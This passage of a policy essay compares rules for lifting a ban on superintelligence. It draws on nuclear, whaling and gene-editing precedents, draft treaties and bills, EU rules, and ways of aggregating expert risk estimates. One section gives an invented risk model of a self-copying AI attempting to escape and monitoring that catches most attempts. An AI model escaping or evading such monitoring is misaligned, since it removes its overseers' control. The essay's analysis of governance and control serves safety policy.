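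The regulator uses the adequate protection standard to decide whether a plant may run, and uses the numerical objectives mainly to decide whether to seek further improvements. If a plant falls short of adequate protection, the regulator must order a repair or shut the plant down, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that it may not consider cost in doing so. If a plant is adequately safe, the regulator can still demand improvements, but normally only if they would make a substantial difference and the benefit justifies the cost. When a plant's risk is already well below the numerical objectives, the staff will usually not pursue further improvements.

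The flexible wording proved useful after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The regulator ordered American plants to prepare extra pumps and generators for a long loss of power. It justified the order as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the equipment was worth its price. If a binding numerical limit had been in force, a plant's owner could have replied that the plant's calculated risk was below the limit before the accident and still was.

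The same flexibility leaves people unsure what the numbers are for. Twelve years after the policy statement, Callan (1998), in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, listed clarifying the role of the goals among the reasons to amend the statement. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, sent the commissioners a revised version of it. In 2024 the commissioners told their staff to remove the objectives from a draft licensing rule that would have made them binding for new types of reactor.

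In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations by November 2026 and to reconsider its assumption that even a very small dose of radiation carries some risk. An executive order can't repeal the adequate-protection test, but the commissioners decide what counts as adequate, so they could accept more risk without a change to the statute. If the statute contained a number, Congress would have to change it, and the size of the change would be public.

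### Clarity, gaming and durability

| | Heritable gene editing | Commercial whaling | US nuclear safety goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Safety resolved and broad societal consensus | Review on scientific advice by 1990 | Adequate protection, with 0.1% objectives beneath it |
| Who judged | Successive expert committees; in law, each legislature | Member governments, by three-quarters majority | The regulator, subject to the courts |
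| Clarity | Low: nobody defined consensus | High for catch limits, low for ending the ban | High for the numbers, low for the binding test |
| Gaming or evasion | He Jiankui ignored it; committees weakened it | False catch reports, "research" whaling, aid to voting countries | Room to redefine "adequate" or adjust the calculation |
| Durability | Ban still in force in most places; condition diluted | Ban still in force; three countries whale commercially | Both standards in use for about 40 years |

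The clarity of the condition for lifting the ban did not decide the outcome in any of these three cases. The whaling formula is the clearest rule, but governments put it aside because they disagreed about something it did not measure. The ban on gene editing lasted even though nobody knew what would count as a societal consensus, because legislators had written separate prohibitions that took effort to repeal. A ban on superintelligence could last for the same reason, whatever the condition for lifting it.

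The two bans held up better than the conditions for lifting them. That should worry developers more than supporters of a ban, but it is bad for both if it drives a country out of an agreement. The nuclear standards have stayed in use for four decades, partly because missing an objective does not automatically close a plant. If it did, the industry would have had far more reason to attack the calculated figures. The nuclear case therefore provides little evidence about whether a probability cap would survive if permission to build depended on it.

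It also does not show that a regulator can verify a tiny risk in a new technology. Engineers could count the failures of pumps, valves and generators, and by 1986 they had run commercial reactors for decades. The IWC's scientists likewise had a simple biological model and could check their population estimates with another survey.

People could also try all three activities on a small scale, so the authorities could discover that a condition was too weak and correct it afterwards. Norway could resume whaling without wiping out the whales, and if its quotas proved too high, surveys would show the decline in time to lower them. He Jiankui's experiment wrongly put a few children at risk, but it did not endanger everyone else. After the accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor, regulators wrote better rules.

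The three countries outside the whaling moratorium kill perhaps one or two thousand whales a year, but a single country outside a ban on superintelligence could cause the catastrophe the ban was meant to prevent. There might be no chance to respond after the first serious breach. Countries would also be more tempted to break away from a ban on superintelligence. Whale meat has a small market and few parents need heritable editing, whereas companies and armed forces everywhere would want a superintelligence they believed they could control.

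## What draft laws and treaties say about lifting a ban

Countries would be less tempted to break away from a ban on superintelligence if they believed it would end once superintelligence could be built safely. Since late 2025, researchers, campaigners and legislators have drafted at least four texts to stop superintelligence or the data centres behind it. None contains a numerical limit on risk or a condition for ending a ban on superintelligence itself.

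### A treaty of unlimited duration

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, wrote the most detailed international proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Statement and drafts a full treaty to show how such a prohibition could work. Member countries would ban superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They would also ban AI training that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations.

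Under the draft, the agreement "shall be of unlimited duration", but its members could amend it. Amendments would need a consensus of the Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. Other countries could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. Two governments could therefore legalise superintelligence for the whole world, and either one alone could keep the ban in place. The Council could admit more members, but each would get a veto, so the ban would become harder to lift as the Council became more representative.

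The treaty does not require the Council to show that superintelligence is safe before it lifts the ban. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that governments might adopt. Alignment researchers would need a "years-long track record" of solving problems and an established consensus that their methods work for superintelligence. The suggested conditions also include strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Leaders might want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power as well.

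The requirement for a track record improves on the Statement's consensus test, because a government can fill a panel with sympathetic scientists more easily than it can fake a record of solving problems for years. But the list leaves out public support.

The ban could also weaken without an amendment. A technical body could raise the limit on training or approve exceptions to it, unless the US or China vetoed the change. A series of small exceptions might eventually allow something close to superintelligence without a vote to lift the ban.

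Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely. They never say what chance would be acceptable. The numerical limits in their treaty apply to computing operations and chips. They would prefer to limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it.

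### The British bill

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill that Alex Sobel introduced in September, according to Mondaq. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence a crime punishable by up to life in prison. The draft sets no expiry date for the ban, no review of it and no condition for lifting it. Ministers would have to review other measures, including the precautions they impose on AI developers. An emergency order to a company would lapse after six months unless ministers renewed it. The ban would last until Parliament repealed it, which a later majority could do at any time.

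Evidence that a superintelligence was safe would do little to help its developer in court. A judge deciding whether the developer had been reckless would have to consider its precautions against building a superintelligence, but precautions meant to manage the risks of a finished one would not count.

ControlAI's definition of superintelligence covers only AI that can seriously damage British security. A developer might therefore argue that a system under reliable control is not a superintelligence. If a court agreed, proof of control would become an unwritten way out of the ban. The argument would probably fail, because the definition depends on whether the system's abilities would let it defeat the armed forces, police and government.

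The draft also bans AI systems from doing AI research with substantial autonomy, including testing other AI systems. This could cover automated safety research, which some companies hope will solve alignment. Scher and colleagues think relying on it is an irresponsible gamble, because the first systems able to do the work might not be trustworthy. But if the companies are right, the ban would outlaw the fastest way to make superintelligence safe.

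The draft refers to "substantial" and "material" risks without giving a probability for either. According to Mondaq, the Commons was due to consider Sobel's bill on 13 November, without government backing. On 18 November, Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that a different MP would open the first such debate, which suggests that MPs had not debated Sobel's bill on 13 November.

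### Two American bills

Bernie Sanders has sponsored a bill with a detailed exit clause and another that would ban superintelligence permanently. In March he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which would stop companies from building or upgrading large AI data centres. Its opening findings, which explain why Congress should act, quote the Statement's call for scientific consensus and public buy-in, and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes out humanity. The bill gives no other probability of catastrophe.

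Under the exit clause, construction could resume once Congress had passed laws that "expressly" ended the moratorium and met a list of aims. The laws would have to make federal officials approve AI products before release and ensure that the products did not threaten "the future of humanity". They would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers, protect people from higher electricity bills, and let local communities reject a data centre. The clause does not use the Statement's tests or Hinton's number.

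This is the clearest exit clause in the four texts, because anyone could check whether Congress had passed a law ending the moratorium. But it would be weak protection, because one Congress can't bind the next, so a later one could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the aims.

The September bill would "permanently ban" superintelligence and "temporarily pause" advanced AI, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, gives no end point for the ban and no probability of harm at which it could be lifted. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Congress would have to act again to reverse the ban.

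The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Landes. It would end when a new federal agency was "up and running" and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Sanders wants "the most knowledgeable scientists in our country" to develop the rules, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. But under a president who wanted faster AI development, the agency could end the pause quickly by writing weak rules.

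The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have also given two definitions of the AI that would be permanently banned. Their summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", while their press release in the Orlando Advocate covers AI that exceeds people across most domains. Under the summary's definition, a regulator might decide that some of today's systems are already superintelligent, and the permanent ban would then cover systems that were meant to be allowed after the pause.

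Sanders's main reason for the ban is to stop systems "that humanity cannot fully control", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. If researchers learned to control a superintelligence, this reason would no longer apply, but the ban would remain. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the ban, seems to have a shorter one in mind. He said that a ban would be positive "for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

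| Text | What it would stop | How the halt could end | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | Superintelligence, and training above 10²⁴ operations | No condition; amendment by consensus of the Executive Council | None in the treaty |
| ControlAI's draft of the British bill | Superintelligence and some work leading towards it | No clause; repeal by Parliament | None |
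| Sanders-Casar summary, permanent ban | Superintelligence | No end stated; a new act of Congress | None |
| Sanders-Casar summary, temporary pause | Advanced AI | A new agency has rules and model reviews in place | None |
| Sanders's data-centre bill | Building or upgrading large AI data centres | New laws meet a list of aims and expressly end it | Hinton's 10–20%, in the findings only |

### Would a number split the Statement's supporters?

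Steve Bannon and Susan Rice could both sign the Statement without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable, or even on why superintelligence should wait. Scher and colleagues also expect people to support their treaty for different reasons. They note that people may support a halt even if they do not fear that AI will escape human control, and some might mainly fear mass unemployment, war or surveillance. Because the Statement requires public buy-in, these objections would still count after scientists declare superintelligence safe. A cap on the probability of extinction would not address them, because a system could meet the cap and still put most people out of work.

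A number would also divide the people who do fear extinction, though perhaps less than it seems. Suppose the Statement had demanded a ban until the risk fell below one in 1,000. Someone willing to accept a 1% risk could still sign, since few signatories would put today's risk that low, and the difference between the two limits would matter only once the risk had fallen to 1%. Someone whose limit was one in a million would have to endorse a risk a thousand times higher than they accept. People who never want superintelligence would have to reject any number.

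The organisers could keep more of the cautious signatories by setting a very strict numerical limit on risk. But nobody knows how to show that a developer has met such a limit, so supporters who hope to build superintelligence eventually might see it as a permanent ban.

People with different hopes for superintelligence can support the same ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed Sanders's bill although he thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill, according to Stan. Neither campaign asked its supporters to accept a probability, so we don't know how many would have refused to support a ban with a numerical limit on risk. The Statement's organisers could find out by asking signatories what level of risk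 they would accept.

### The case against a ban

The British government has economic and practical reasons for refusing to back the bill. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that Britain should develop and benefit from the most advanced AI rather than watch "the next technological revolution happen elsewhere". In the same month, the government rejected a proposed "kill switch" for dangerous AI. A spokesperson said blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026).

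The same argument is sound against a ban that applies only in Britain, but weaker against ControlAI's draft bill as a whole, because the bill would also require ministers to seek a worldwide ban.

By the end of November the British government was far more worried about the danger, but it had not moved towards a ban. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a "tipping point" and that he wanted the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had warned him that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

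10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and AI should benefit the public. If governments made the first guardrail a condition for lifting the ban, the institute's warning would be a good reason to keep the ban in place. But governments would have to define "step in", and none of the four guardrails includes a number. The Commons committee that wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable has noticed this gap in British policy. According to Society for Computers & Law, the committee's list of ten weaknesses begins with the lack of risk thresholds and definitions of unacceptable harm.

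President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority and rejects international guardrails. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, according to Landes, but Trump can veto their bills for the rest of his term, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Sanders's permanent ban has little chance of becoming law before that term ends in January 2029 unless Trump changes his mind.

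In the same elections, US communities passed about 33 of roughly 45 local measures on data centres, most of which restricted the centres. Landes attributes these votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and pressure on infrastructure. The votes are better evidence of support for the local conditions in Sanders's March bill than of support for a ban on superintelligence.

Opponents also object that a ban would sacrifice enormous benefits. The Commons committee calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, according to Society for Computers & Law. Much of this gain could come from AI far weaker than superintelligence, so a narrow ban might give up little of it. More would be lost under a broader ban such as the MIRI draft, which would forbid companies to train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese system from early 2025, because training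 R1 took about four times the permitted number of operations. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some useful AI.

A ban could also concentrate power. To enforce the MIRI treaty, governments would have to track AI chips, monitor training and question researchers. As a last resort, the treaty would allow them to attack a facility that was building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse such powers. But they think the present course is more dangerous, since "perhaps 1-10 individuals" might control an obedient superintelligence built by a company.

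Their reply is persuasive if the alternative is an unregulated race, but less so if governments could regulate the companies strictly without a ban. The treaty's unlimited duration also strengthens the objection, because governments would have no date or condition for giving up their surveillance powers. People who distrust governments should therefore want a clear exit condition as much as developers do.

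Some industry leaders would rather slow AI development than ban any part of it. In a November essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed laws requiring risk assessments, testing, audits and independent evaluators, along with measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Pacing would let researchers study each new system before anyone builds a stronger one, whereas a strict ban would leave them no new systems to study.

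Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so developers who move slowly could still go too far. Pacing also needs a standard for deciding when the next step is safe, and people would argue again at each step over whether to set that standard in words or as a number.

In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) criticises them for arguing "far less fully" that a treaty is the best remedy and that governments must adopt it now. This leaves a gap in MIRI's case for a treaty, because someone could accept the book's account of the danger and still prefer pacing AI development.

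### Could Washington and Beijing agree?

The United States and China could probably agree on a vague principle more easily than on a number or a procedure. Burnham wants governments to accept that humans must always remain in control of AI. China's president, Xi Jinping, has said in very similar words that AI will "always remain under human control", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). But Xi's words could be a prediction or a demand, and neither leader has said what evidence would show that people were in control. China's government has also reacted coolly to warnings from American companies. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson responded to an essay by Amodei by complaining about "fearmongering".

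Arms-control treaties often use numbers to avoid arguments about words. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Compliance with the limit was still disputed for years. The US estimated the size of Soviet tests from distant seismic readings and said Moscow had probably broken the limit, but many seismologists thought the American estimates were too high. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after scientists from each country had measured an explosion at the other's test site.

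No instrument can measure the probability that a superintelligence will cause a catastrophe. Suppose the US and China agree to cap that probability at 0.1%. The US estimates the risk from its own project at 0.05%, while China estimates it at 2%.

If the treaty took the average of the two estimates, China's figure alone would keep the result at 1% or more, ten times the cap, even if the US claimed that the risk was zero. The countries could instead use the geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates multiplied together, which gives extreme high figures less weight. The US could then meet the cap by lowering its own estimate to 0.005%, since

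√(0.00005 × 0.02) = 0.001

One method lets China block the project by exaggerating the risk, and the other lets the US approve it by understating the risk. If the treaty required both estimates to be below the cap, each country would have a veto, so approval would depend on the two countries' joint judgement even though the treaty set a shared number.

Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in writing before it could start. Each government could rely on its own inspector, so neither would need to trust the other's opinion. The same arrangement could apply to the larger decision of lifting the ban.

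A treaty requiring a joint judgement would be harder to sign than one setting a probability cap, because each government would have to admit that its rival could veto its most valuable project. But it would probably cause fewer disputes later. If two governments signed a cap without agreeing on who estimates the risk, they would only postpone that argument until one of them was ready to build.

The country that was behind would still have a reason to refuse, however safe the project was. The globally monitored project that Scher and colleagues suggest could reduce this problem, because neither country would win by building first. The two governments would then have to agree on who controls the result.

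Numerical limits are more useful for keeping a ban in place than for deciding when to lift it, because both countries can count chips and computing operations. These limits would still need revision. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third of its previous value each year. If that continued for five years, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. This trend is the main reason their treaty also restricts research into better methods.

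The US or China could also leave the treaty. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice, and a departing country would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could use force to stop it. That threat might deter a small state, but other countries seem unlikely to carry it out against the US or China, which both have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions failed to stop North Korea after it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. They suggest that the US and China could each hold a switch to permanently disable the other's chips. Both governments would have to agree to this while they still trusted each other enough to sign.

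## Rules that combine expert agreement, public consent and a number

Legislators could combine a consensus test with a probability cap in a single rule, because experts need a limit on how much risk counts as safe, and applying that limit requires deciding whose estimate counts.

### The joint rule

Suppose a law names a panel of n experts, and each expert gives a probability p that a project will cause a catastrophe. The law permits the project if

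(number of experts with p ≤ ε) / n ≥ q

Here ε is the cap on risk, and q is the share of the panel that must estimate the risk to be at or below ε. In the Statement's terms, q specifies how broad the consensus must be and ε defines "safely". The rule is an illustration, and none of the draft laws and treaties contains it.

Suppose ten experts assess a project under a 0.1% cap on risk. Seven put the risk at 0.01%, two at 1% and one at 20%.

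| Way of combining the estimates | Result | Verdict under a 0.1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.01% | Passes |
| Geometric mean | About 0.05% | Passes |
| Mean | About 2.2% | Fails |
| Joint rule with q at 70% | 7 of 10 agree | Passes |
| Joint rule with q at 90% | 7 of 10 agree | Fails |

The experts and the cap are the same in every row, so the verdict depends on how the law combines the estimates. The cap matters little here, since raising it from 0.02% to 0.9% would not change the verdict under the median, the mean or either version of the joint rule. The choice of panel matters more than the cap. Under the 70% rule, a government could block the project by replacing just one of the seven reassured experts with a worried one.

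### Which average to use

A minister who thinks each expert is equally likely to be correct should use the mean. Her own probability of catastrophe should then be 2.2%, of which two percentage points come from the expert who said 20%. Even if she excluded his estimate, the mean of the other nine would be 0.23%, which is still more than twice the cap.

However, the mean gives a veto to anyone whose estimate is above n × ε, the panel size times the cap, because the mean then exceeds the cap even if everyone else answers zero. On a panel of ten with a 0.1% cap, any estimate above 1% is enough. The European Union already consults a scientific panel of 60 experts on AI, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If a panel of that size used the mean with the same cap, one member who put the risk above 6% could block a project. The median researcher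 in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10%, though that estimate was for AI in general.

Under the joint rule, an expert who already puts the risk above the cap gains nothing by exaggerating, because an estimate of 100% counts the same as one of 1%. But sincere estimates of extreme risk get no extra weight either. If the three worried experts were all certain that the project would kill everyone, the project would still pass with 70% agreement, although a minister who trusted all ten experts equally should then put the risk at about 30%.

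The geometric mean, here the tenth root of the product of the ten estimates, is suitable when the experts are all estimating the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. As with the American and Chinese estimates, a single low answer can pull it down, and a single zero would make it zero.

Analysts can also give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. In this example, the weighted mean would meet the cap only if the expert who said 20% had a weight below 0.5%. It is hard to imagine a test that would justify a weight that low.

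No formula solves this problem, because the panel does not agree. The mean of its estimates is about 220 times the median, and it would be useful to find out why one member says 20%. He may have noticed a flaw that the others missed, or he may have misread the design. A law could require the panel to answer his objection in writing and then vote again. It should also set the method of combining the estimates before anyone sees them. Otherwise, a government could choose whichever average gave the verdict it wanted.

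### Using risk limits to set capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper by three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes a less direct way to use a number. It defines a risk threshold as a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be, so a probability cap is one kind. It recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

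A risk model connects the risk limit to capability thresholds by mapping the ways a system's abilities could lead to harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the limit for loss of control is 0.1% a year. Suppose also that analysts estimate a system able to copy itself to outside computers would have a 5% chance of trying to escape in a given year, and that an attempt would have a 10% chance of succeeding. The yearly risk is then 0.5%, five times the limit. If monitoring would stop nine out of ten otherwise successful attempts, the risk falls to 0.05%, which is within the limit. The ability to self-copy therefore becomes a capability threshold, and any system that reaches it must have the monitoring.

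Koessler and colleagues prefer this indirect route because developers can test a model's abilities much more reliably than they can estimate its risk. But a company that sets capability thresholds without a risk limit can't tell whether the thresholds are set at the right level. It might tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to look at a risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. And a risk limit leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, unlike a rule that prescribes particular ones.

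They accept that the estimates are unreliable and that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. One of their remedies is to divide a disaster into steps and have a different assessor estimate the probability of each. For a biological attack, the steps might run from having the idea to releasing the weapon. Using several assessors makes it harder for one person to steer the result, but small errors can multiply. If five assessors each gave half the true probability for their step, the combined estimate would be 32 times too low.

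Because of these problems, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. For example, a company that exceeded a threshold might have to notify its regulator, which could then veto the project.

Their advice fits companies that release one model after another, but it is harder to apply to lifting a ban. A capability threshold helps decide when to stop, but a superintelligence would be past every such threshold by definition. Somebody would then have only the safeguards to assess, and would still have to decide whether they made the risk low enough. If the number may only inform that decision, the law needs another test to settle it.

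### What the European Union requires

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set risk limits, because the public bears the risk. Since then, the EU has required the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it mostly lets them set the limits. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalised on 10 July 2025 (Zacherl, *Code of Practice*, 2025), describes how these companies can show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, 2025).

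Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces the chapter. A company that signs the code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate". The company must also define risk tiers by what a model can do, and it may add risk estimates to them. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached. When the company judges whether the risks are acceptable, it must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or somebody gets around its safeguards. It may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

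The company must then justify that finding in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A law that lifted a ban on superintelligence should copy this requirement and make the ban return automatically if any of the listed conditions occurred. Otherwise the developer and the regulator would have to argue about what a bad result meant while the system was running.

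These provisions set no maximum probability of harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose the level of risk they consider acceptable but must set it in advance, so they can't adjust it just before a release. The evaluation group METR has written a template to help companies meet the code. The template's example of an unacceptable tier for cyberattacks describes what a model can do without human help and gives no probability of harm.

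The EU has therefore adopted the capability thresholds that GovAI recommended without the public risk limit that was supposed to guide them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, complains that the AI Office has to enforce the law using definitions that companies have partly written, and proposes a public taxonomy showing how each company defines "safe" and decides when to stop testing. This would make companies easier to compare, but they would still choose how much risk everyone else has to bear.

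The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and reports that some concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office could therefore still disagree with a company that called its own risks acceptable, but these requests don't show that it will.

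### Three designs

The three designs below combine expert agreement, public consent and a numerical limit on risk as conditions for lifting the ban. They differ mainly in who can block a project and who can change the limit.

| Design | How the ban would end | Where the design comes from |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | Scientists agree, the public consents and the estimated risk is below the cap | Constructed for comparison, by adding a cap to the Statement's two tests |
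| A number, then a vote | Only projects below the cap go to a public vote | Constructed for comparison, from elements in Koessler and colleagues |
| Words in the treaty, numbers in guidance | A technical body decides what number "acceptable" means, and can revise it | Partly from Miotti, with precedents in US nuclear regulation |

### All conditions together

Requiring every condition best protects against approving a dangerous project, but it also means that failing any one condition can block a safe project. Suppose a safe project has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, and a dangerous one has a 20% chance. The dangerous project would pass all three less than 1% of the time, but the safe one would fail at least one about half the time. People who opposed superintelligence for other reasons could also use any of the tests to block a project, as happened with whaling.

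Supporters of a ban could fairly reply that a developer who fails can improve the project and apply again, but repeated applications would weaken the protection. A developer who applied five times with a dangerous project would have about a 4% chance of passing at least once, if chance alone decided each attempt. The law should therefore allow a new application only after a substantial change to the design.

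The calculation also depends on the tests being independent, which they wouldn't be if the scientists, the risk assessors and the voters all relied on the same report. Legislators could remove one veto with almost no downside by using the joint rule, which merges the scientists' agreement with the cap. The project would then need approval only from the panel and the public.

### A number, then a vote

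Many industries use two risk limits. Koessler and colleagues give the example of British nuclear regulation, where a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two limits, operators must typically reduce the risk until further safety measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators could in theory apply a different criterion in this range, and elsewhere they mention one, the consent of the people affected.

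For superintelligence, the upper limit could screen projects before a vote. If it were 1%, a project with a 10% risk would never reach a vote, so no campaign could win approval for it. There should be no risk level below which a developer can skip the vote, since people may have good reasons to refuse even a safe superintelligence.

The main weakness is false precision. Voters who read that a project has "a risk of 0.01%" may think somebody has measured it, when the same panel's estimates could also be combined to give 2.2%. The obvious remedy is to show voters all ten estimates instead of an average.

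A rough screen could remove a project whose risk every expert puts at 10% or more, and defenders of the design could argue that a screen only has to remove such clearly dangerous projects. But with a 1% screen, the ten-expert project would pass on its median and fail on its mean, so legislators would still have to choose between them. They should probably use the mean. If the screen wrongly lets a project through, the vote is unlikely to correct the mistake, since voters know about the risk mainly from what the panel has told them. With the mean, though, an expert who exaggerates the risk could keep a safe project off the ballot.

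### Words in the treaty, numbers in guidance

Miotti's plan for an international institution would let that institution decide what counts as "acceptable" risk and revise the limits on computing power as researchers found ways to get more from the same hardware. The institution could build powerful AI once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that they could do so safely. Miotti describes this as democratic oversight, but the plan includes no public vote, so a treaty that followed it would need to add one.

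American nuclear regulators already work in a similar way, with numerical goals under a legal standard of "adequate" protection. In the EU, officials have started to add guidance under the GPAI Code of Practice, without having to amend the AI Act. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's rules on who in a company must manage risk, and turns one of them into a detailed checklist.

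This design is probably the easiest to adopt, because governments could sign the treaty without first agreeing on a number. The technical body could also correct the number as methods of estimating risk improve. But whoever writes the guidance could end the ban in practice by raising the risk limit, and could find a respectable precedent for almost any figure. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

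A treaty could guard against this by making the limit easier to tighten than to loosen. The technical body could lower it at once, but could raise it only after a year's public notice and a vote of the member countries. But officials who knew the limit would be hard to raise might start with a lax one, so the members should also vote on the first number.
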